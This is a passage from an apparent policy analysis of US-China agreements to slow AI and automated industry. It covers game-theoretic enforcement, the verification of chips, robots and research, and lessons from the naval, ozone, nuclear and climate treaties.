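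Their premise is plausible, but it creates a problem, because Gan finds that agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader, relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months, not 12. At the assumed price of monitoring, no agreement could begin. If the countries were also equal in capability, a cheater would be ahead on the first day, and everything would depend on how long a lead it needed for a decisive advantage. With 12 months, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. With six, it never is. The deal that is easiest to enforce is the one China has most reason to refuse. (At half the price of monitoring, an agreement with the follower that catches up in 4.4 months becomes possible again, at least at first.)

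Trade pressure would make a race less attractive to China. If American restrictions lowered China's payoff by 0.3 when both countries race, China would have more to gain from an agreement and more to lose if inspectors caught it cheating. By Gan's formula, a window of 5.9 months would then be enough instead of 6.89, and the agreement could last until about month 23. But if the restrictions lowered that payoff by more than 0.4 and applied no matter which country had cheated, China would rather wait than respond to an American breakout. The United States could then cheat without fear of a response, and China would have little reason to sign.

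However, Beijing may not believe the threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage in 2025 because it feared upsetting a trade truce. In December 2025, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, it paused a plan for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. If the administration wouldn't risk the truce over an intrusion of that size, it will struggle to convince anyone that it would do so over a treaty on training runs. Its approach was still unsettled a year later, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology controls as being at a crossroads between deal-making with China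 and strict enforcement.

China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has become less dependent on the American market and has shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. In the game, a trade war that hurt both countries would make agreement easier, because each would have more to gain from a deal. In practice, though, the side that is hurt sooner is likely to give way, and that might be the United States.

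Pressure might also persuade Beijing that the treaty itself is a weapon. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan that combined a slowdown with a ban on selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Chinese government dismissed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, said that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. Throttling trade would strengthen their argument. Salib's proposal differs from Amodei's in using restrictions as a threat to obtain a mutual deal. That difference might matter to a negotiator, but a public losing its export jobs could easily miss it.

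NIPP (2026), an American think tank on security policy, argues that China already favours arms control on AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. If that were right, China would sign without trade pressure, and the pressure would do little to make it comply. Analogies are weak support for such a strong claim about China's intentions. Even if it is true, Gan's model still applies, because it assumes that either state will cheat whenever it would gain by doing so. NIPP's argument is therefore mainly a reason to ask how good the monitoring would be.

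In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier made a more cooperative proposal, that both governments back a single laboratory so that neither would come second. This would also reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers the risk in Armstrong's model. But the United States would have to share its lead, and it has shown even less interest in that than in a trade war.

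### When proof of compliance is itself a danger

In Gan's model, monitoring costs only money, but governments have usually worried that it would expose them to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Gan cites, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom limit arms because the transparency that proves compliance can threaten the security of the state that provides it. An inspector who can confirm that a country has only a hundred missiles may also learn where they are, which would give the country's rival a list of targets and might make an attack more attractive than it was before the treaty. For many weapons, any transparency sufficient to rule out cheating may also leave the state too exposed to attack.

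Gan's game can include this exposure as an added cost per unit of monitoring. At the start of the pause, no agreement is possible if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit. Inspections cost 27, so a security cost above 20 would rule out an agreement that both states could afford and would otherwise prefer to a race. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to look more closely, so both the exposure and the cost of inspections grow.

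Data centres are large and hard to hide, so a register of their locations would probably reveal less to an adversary than a list of mobile missiles would. The work done inside them is more sensitive. Inspectors who examined a training run closely enough to judge whether it was legal might learn the algorithms behind it, and copying those algorithms would help the rival catch up faster after a breakout. Inspectors might also see military or intelligence work running on the same chips. The AI 2040 agreement deliberately exposes both sides, which is bearable only while neither thinks it could destroy the other's compute and keep its own. A less dangerous agreement would need inspections that could establish whether a data centre was training a forbidden model while revealing almost nothing else about it.

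## Verification studies: whether chips, research and factories could be checked

Inspectors cannot yet check a data centre's work discreetly. Since about 2023, researchers in a new field called AI verification have been designing ways for parties to an agreement to check each other's compliance. Most of their work concerns chips, which are the easiest to check. Robots and factories would be harder, and research harder still.

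### Counting chips

Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. If a plant refused inspection, the other parties could cut off its supply of equipment. A secret plant for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

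Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. In *AI 2040*, each side becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

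States could also look for hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In a test by Joshua Clymer, a program found every data centre above that size in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but sites would be harder to find if a state tried to hide them.

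Satellites could help a great deal to enforce Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP, but much less to enforce the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, would take 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap at half the chips' peak 8-bit speed, but only 12 days to reach MIRI's ceiling. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach the cap and 28 hours to reach the ceiling.

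Developers are also learning to train one model across many small sites. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. There would at least be few enough large sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities.

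### What inspectors would do at a data centre

A count of chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. In the system that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose, owners would declare their large clusters and, confidentially, the work they ran on them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- It obeyed the rules.
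- The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale.
- The country has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as the weakest of its four checks.

Suppose a company declares a permitted training run. Inspectors pick segments at random and rerun them on separate computers to see whether they get roughly the same results. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. The inspectors then test the finished model. They also compare the data centre's electricity use with what the declared work should have needed, look for computing time that the company can't explain, and match the chips on site against the factory's records.

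The repeat runs could take place on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, and the company would control what information left the building, which might be only a yes or a no. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described building such clusters as one of the field's open problems.

They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In Gan's example, deterring a breakout takes at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. Six independent methods with a 32% chance each would together catch 90% of breakouts, and three would catch 69%. Real methods would overlap, though, and each would add to the cost of monitoring, which can make an agreement impossible in Gan's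 model.

The design also assumes large violations, involving thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 5,000 H100s at half their peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40 times the MIRI ceiling. A system that detects violations of this size could still miss many smaller violations of the MIRI draft.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware measures and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table gives some of these ratings, along with Baker and colleagues' view of the methods that rely on people.

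| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Available now |
| Using cloud companies' billing records | Available now |
| Estimating computing from a site's power use | Available now, but only roughly |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available now, effectiveness unclear |
| Locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a signal | Needs engineering, but no new science |
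| Proving what a training run did | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several governments to approve each large run electronically | Speculative |

Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to mislead it.

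Ansari also cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, China may be making many more of its own advanced chips. The counters could spread faster if the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, because new chips would make up two-thirds of the stock after one year and eight-ninths after two. A freeze on chip production would slow industry most, but it would leave the world with its old chips, so inspectors would have to attach devices to existing hardware, possibly millions of them. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in under two years. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the technology as needing research and development.

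A simpler idea is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a finished model can mostly get by with sending and receiving text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a link of about one megabit per second to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world.

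Slow links would work poorly for robots, because a single robot's camera can send more than a megabit per second. Inspectors would have to allow a factory's chips much faster links, and could then conclude less from those links.

As a last resort, the parties could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be reliable, but it would stop every robot that depended on those chips.

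### Robots and factories as objects of inspection

Scher and Thiergart discuss robots in only a few sentences. They suggest that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their parts for early warning of automation, using financial data and occasional inspections. They rate this as highly feasible within one or two years, because robots in wide commercial use are easier to monitor than a secret robotics programme. However, enforcing a cap would be much harder than providing early warning.

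To judge whether a cap could be checked, we have to reason from the features of the industry. As a starting point, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is tied into the rest of the economy. The comparison below is a judgement, not the result of a study.

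| | AI chips | Robots and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few companies | Many, with more entering |
| Visibility | Large data centres are visible from space | Large sites, heavy power use and constant deliveries |
| Unit to count | Operations per second | None that fits every machine |
| Smallest violation that matters | Perhaps thousands of chips | Probably hundreds of thousands of robots |
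| Time available to detect it | Days to months | Months |
| Secrets at risk | Algorithms and military computing | Production methods and arms output |

Telling civilian uses from military ones would be less of a problem than in an arms treaty, because a cap on robots would count all of them, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would have to decide what counts as a robot. They would also need access to car plants, mines and warehouses, most of which have nothing to do with AI policy and have operators who would resent the visits.

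On the other hand, inspectors would have more time. In Binder's two-country example, a country that secretly returned to full reinvestment would be only about 10% ahead after three months. By then, inspectors would probably have detected its new factories from their electricity use and freight traffic.

A register of chips would be a poor substitute for counting robots. By Binder's central estimates, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips could control about 82 million robots, roughly the number *AI 2040* allows the United States alone in 2032. Some robots would also carry ordinary processors, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

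Electricity, which limits every other industry in Binder's model, looks like a better target. Power stations are large, and utilities already meter what they supply, so governments could use existing methods to check a cap on electricity growth.

### Research

Research is hard to check because it can take so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that around half of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a cluster big enough to attract attention.

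Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists 28 measures that could help. Eight are meant to detect secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five to check how owners use registered chips, and three to limit the development or spread of dangerous models and methods.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem the best way to find secret projects. Rewards could be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In declared laboratories, AI systems could read the code and call in a human inspector only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also review the methods behind every large training run. A secret team might still discover a better algorithm, but using it on a registered cluster would risk exposure.

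Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start quickly, while many checks on chip use need a lot of development first. Scher is uncertain how easy research restrictions would be to verify and gives no detection rates. The paper also leaves open which research an agreement would ban, which makes it hard to estimate how often inspectors would catch violations.

Restrictions on research might slow progress a lot even if some people evaded them. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10%, algorithms that had been getting three times as efficient each year would improve by only 12% a year. This assumes that people do the research. Scher already considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and once AI systems can do the research, these centres would no longer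 need scientists who might reveal them.

### Which options governments could lose for good

Threefold yearly progress is at the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If research continued freely, that would be enough to match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today after about seven years at the slow rate, but after less than two at the fast one. If research effort were cut to a tenth, the fast rate would still be about 50% a year.

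Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer; the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of AI that can run and spread without people |
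| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Loss of trust in chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; lack of deterrence |

Barnett adds that a wide enough spread of hardware might be effectively irreversible too, although the table puts it in the middle group.

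A government can't prove that it has deleted a trained model, because developers make many copies during training and even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

This matters less for industrial growth than for superintelligence. A hidden copy of a model that can run a factory is of little use without the factory, and controlling millions of robots would take a great many chips. Limits on electricity, factories and chip production could therefore slow industrial growth even after the model existed.

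The ratings are Barnett's judgement and include no probabilities. Like Scher, he works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so one would expect him to stress urgency. He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He suggests fairly cheap precautions, such as putting location trackers in new chips and selling small customers computing time instead of hardware.

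### Why military sites are a sticking point

Inspections are most likely to expose military secrets where the same chips serve both commercial and defence work. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector checking a training run at such a site could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. A rival could also store the inspection data and learn more from it later with better AI. A country with no secret AI programme has much the same problem, because it has to convince others that its closed sites contain nothing forbidden.

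Exempting military sites would work only if the exemption were small compared with the training threshold. As with hidden data centres, 10,000 exempt H100s would matter far more under the MIRI ceiling than under Aguirre's cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities so that inspectors don't have to enter those facilities. This is sensible for new buildings but doesn't deal with chips already inside military sites. For those, Barnett suggests checking satellite images, power supplies and purchase records, which would give less certainty than a visit.

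A limit on robots would run into the same difficulty at arms factories, because an inspector who counted the robots in a missile plant would learn something about how many missiles it could make.

Daley argues that the problem reinforces itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more access. Scientists can't determine how much doubt is acceptable, just as they couldn't in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three nuclear inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

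### Designs without a trial between rivals

None of these studies reports a trial between rival states. A design study can identify a plausible way to establish each fact inspectors need, and it can expose gaps, as Koopmanschap and Barten do for small data centres. It can't measure how often a method would catch a determined government, or show whether military commanders would let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress.

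Willing partners have run some trials. Britain's AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. In nuclear disarmament, UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a practice inspection at a Swiss military site, with procedures modelled on those of earlier arms treaties. The exercise showed that the approach was workable and revealed difficulties that can arise on site, though Switzerland had no nuclear weapons to hide.

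Daley wants rivals to test methods jointly before they negotiate a treaty. The scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining experience sooner by trying the methods on chips that American companies sell abroad. Officials could inspect data centres by video, ask buyers at short notice to return particular chips, or check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Smugglers would have good reason to try to defeat the location check, so it would be tested against real opponents, though few would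 have the resources of a state.

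## Past treaties: how often they slowed a technology or an industry

No rival states have yet tested an AI treaty, but states have concluded more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects, and researchers have measured the effects of a few dozen. Most of those studied, outside trade and finance, seem to have achieved little.

### What the pooled evidence shows

The broadest study of treaties' effects, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, took ten years and appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They converted the results to a common scale and pooled them by policy area.

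*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The studies it covers associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

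The common scale was the Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of error. A large study therefore scores higher than a small one that finds the same effect, and the pooled scores don't measure how many ships or tonnes of gas a treaty prevented.

Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The evidence for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from only two treaties, both environmental. This is weak evidence against AI proposals that focus mainly on inspection, which enforcement also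 requires.

Studies found that treaties had the largest effects when states signed them, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when they entered into force. Hoffman argues that this is because negotiating and signing change how governments think. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change, in which case the treaty reflects the change rather than causing it. Similarly, Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties with few parties may do better because those parties already agreed with one another. A treaty between the United States and China would have few parties, but it might not have this advantage because the two countries are not like-minded.

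More recent research on narrower questions is more favourable to treaties. *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies*, a review of 44 papers, concludes that environmental clauses in trade agreements generally help the environment, though the size of the benefit depends on their design. In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt compared each country with itself over time as the performance of six environmental organisations changed between 2008 and 2018. Going from the worst performance to the best reduced fine-particle pollution from about 26.3 to 25.5 units, or 3%. Organisations did more good when member states had less control over them, but the United States and China would not readily give an AI agency that independence.

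None of this research measures how much a treaty slowed an industry. Four older cases are more relevant because each treaty limited something that people were actively building or producing. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they can show how a limit works or fails, but not how often limits succeed.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the leading naval powers were planning fleets they could hardly afford. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the U.S. Congress had also approved a huge expansion. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to roughly 500,000 tons of such ships each, Japan to 300,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each.

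Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. That is nearly 1.8 million tons, more than the 1.3 million the three countries were allowed to keep. Some of the tonnage given up had never been built, however. In the opening American proposal, eight of the 25 ships that Japan was to give up existed only as plans.

Navies then built cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number, and 10,000 tons promptly became the standard size. In Hansard (1928), the record of the British Parliament, the navy minister reported that Britain and its empire had completed seven cruisers of this size, were building six and planned three more. The United States was building eight, and a bill before the Senate would have added fifteen.

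If both countries had built all 39 cruisers, those ships would have totaled 390,000 tons. Adding the treaty's full allowance for aircraft carriers, 135,000 tons per country, would bring the total to 660,000 tons. The two countries had given up 1.36 million tons of battleships and battlecruisers. By weight, the new ships would have replaced less than half of that, although Arms Control Wonk calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building a fiction because competition moved elsewhere.

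The Washington Naval Treaty limited navies by weight, which turned out to be a poor measure of naval power. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy, explains that countries had filled most of their battleship allowance and hardly any of their carrier allowance. The treaty also let them convert unfinished hulls into carriers. The United States converted two battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan built *Akagi* and *Kaga* the same way. The limit on battleships thus encouraged countries to build the carriers that later replaced them. A cap on humanoid robots could similarly encourage the building of specialised machines.

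The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments notified one another of new ships, and foreigners could watch the shipyards, where a battleship took years to build. This worked well enough for large ships until the mid-1930s, when Italy began building battleships above the limit and France followed.

Without the treaty, the fleets would probably have been larger, but perhaps not by much. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* records that the American plan behind the treaty set fleets at about half the size the US Navy's planning board had proposed. But American voters had already turned against military spending in the 1920 election, and all five governments wanted to save money. Congress might have rejected half the board's ships even without the treaty.

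The parties took eight years to deal with cruisers. After talks failed in 1927, the London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew, and by 1938 it had begun building two large carriers that no treaty limited. The ceiling on battleships had lasted about 14 years.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries first agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. The world has now phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances that the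 protocol controls. If CFC production had instead grown by 3% a year from 1987, it would have roughly doubled by 2010.

Three provisions kept countries in the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 paid their costs of switching to substitutes. Every member also had to report how much of the chemicals it produced, imported and exported each year.

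The most serious known violation did not show up in the reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer could survive a violation that went unnoticed for six years, but an AI agreement probably could not, because the response window in Gan's example is at most 12 months.

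The protocol also had unusually favourable economics. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the phase-out would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had good reason to give up CFCs without a treaty. Many poorer countries did not, and the trade rules and the fund probably made the most difference there.

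The Montreal Protocol did not slow the industries that used CFCs. The world makes far more refrigerators and air conditioners than it did in 1987, using different gases. Some of the new gases turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties had to agree to limit those too. The protocol is the best precedent for removing a particular product, but slowing the growth of everything that uses the product is a different task.

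### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament.

Six countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. That is about one new nuclear power every four years from 1945. Four more countries have built nuclear weapons since then (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or about one every 14 years, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

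Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material at declared sites and use cameras and seals to confirm that nobody diverts it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and members later agreed on wider powers of inspection.

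The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not slow the nuclear power industry or the arms race between countries that already had weapons. There are now more than 400 power reactors in about 30 countries. The world's stock of warheads rose from roughly 40,000 around 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. An AI treaty on the same pattern would stop most countries from building the most capable systems while the leaders kept expanding, so it would do little to slow an industrial explosion in the United States or China.

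### Greenhouse gases

Limits on carbon dioxide are the nearest precedent for limiting industrial growth, because until recently almost every growing economy burned more fuel. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, over the period 2008 to 2012. China and India had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Most countries that remained bound by their targets met them, helped by the collapse of Soviet industry and later by a recession.

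Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, left the treaty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets, and their binding duties are mainly to submit and report on them. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave even the underlying UN climate convention (CleanLaw, 2026).

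Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. In Taipei Times (2024), two climate economists judge that emissions have risen more slowly than they might have, but that voluntary commitments have proved mostly hollow. It is hard to say how much of the slowing is due to climate agreements. Some of it is due to cheap solar power, and national subsidies did a lot to lower the price.

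*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* offers an explanation for the poor record. If one country breaks its promise, the others can respond by polluting more, but this harms every country, so they have little to threaten it with. A threat to withhold a benefit that only members enjoy, however, can be aimed at one country. The Montreal trade rules did this, as would the ban on selling AI chips to non-members in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

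Governments have also recently tried to cap a growing industry's output directly. Most members of the High-Ambition Coalition, a group of countries seeking a strong plastics treaty, wanted the treaty to include a limit on plastic production. De-la-Torre and Walker (2026), in *Deadlock at INC-5.2*, attribute the failure of the August 2025 talks to deep geopolitical and economic divisions. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a comment in *Nature* that treats the failure as part of a wider pattern in which many meetings and decisions have little effect. Plastic has much less military value than AI, and no country expects plastic to multiply the size of its economy.

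### What the signatories would have done anyway

Governments choose which treaties to join, and they tend to choose those that require little beyond what they already planned to do. This makes treaties look more effective than they are. At the Washington naval conference, Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for a freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the American negotiator agreed to the freeze because he believed, rightly, that Congress would never pay for those bases in peacetime. Böhmelt raises the same problem with environmental organisations, whose members can fully comply with easy targets they set themselves.

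Researchers have studied this selection problem most closely for the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes countries that never wanted nuclear weapons and joined for the benefits from countries that wanted them but joined under pressure and were then constrained. The treaty made a difference only to the second group. The two groups look alike from outside because a country that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

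Of 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, paired members with similar non-members, based partly on each country's estimated likelihood of ratifying. It estimated the yearly chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those chances stayed the same for 20 years, about 75% of non-members and about 20% of members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point.

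That would be a large effect, but a hidden difference between members and non-members could account for it instead. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests suggest that this difference would have to be very large. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question, because governments did not join at random.

There is also a bias toward underestimating treaties, because a treaty may matter a great deal even when all its members wanted the result. In Gan's payoffs, both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither would hold back alone. If a treaty let them trust each other, a statistician might attribute their restraint to their existing preferences rather than to the treaty.

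The statistics also leave out treaties that were never concluded. The PNAS data include neither the plastics treaty nor the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put the world's dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. Estimating an AI treaty's chances from concluded treaties alone ignores the negotiation stage, where the most ambitious treaties fail.

### How AI compares

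The table sets the four cases beside AI and automated industry. The entries are judgements.

| | Battleships | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Greenhouse gases | AI and automated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter most | Three navies | A few producing countries at first | Two superpowers and a few dozen capable states | All large economies | Two countries for AI, plus chip suppliers; many for robots |
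| Substitutes | Cruisers and carriers | Good and fairly cheap | Alliances with nuclear powers | Poor at first, now good for electricity | Older models and human workers |
| Cost of abstaining | Negative, since it saved money | Low | Low for most countries | High | Possibly enormous |
| Visibility | High | Low for small plants | Medium | High | High for large sites, low for research |
| Military value | High | None | Very high | Indirect | High |

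The most worrying difference from past treaties is how much countries would have to give up. Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut one by-product of industry, greenhouse gas emissions, by about 5%, and several of the largest emitters took no part or left. In Binder's model, an automated economy grows 25-fold in a decade even if people keep consuming. A treaty that held back much of that growth would require a larger sacrifice than any government has ever made under a treaty. The NPT offered countries civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons, but an agreement to slow industry would limit the civilian benefit itself.

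AI danger is also harder to measure than nuclear danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no equivalent test can establish beforehand that an AI system will do harm. This objection applies more strongly to limits on what models can do than to limits on chips or power stations, which inspectors can count.

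Governments may also be less willing to accept inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected states to accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, but said this could change as the risks became more pressing. Finke thinks governments ready to negotiate an AI limit would probably fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted unprecedented inspections. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and few leaders today speak about AI in those terms.

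Treaties can also take effect slowly compared with the growth of AI. Delegates negotiated the naval treaty in about three months, which shows that rivals can move quickly, but it took another year and a half to enter into force. AI chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year would roughly quadruple in that year and a half. They would grow about 1,500-fold over the eight years it took to limit cruisers, if such growth could last that long.

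AI chips are more like battleships and CFCs than greenhouse gases because they have so few makers. Nuclear safeguards began from a similar bottleneck, since it is hard to make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. These comparisons support a limit on chip production more than a cap on robots or a ban on research.

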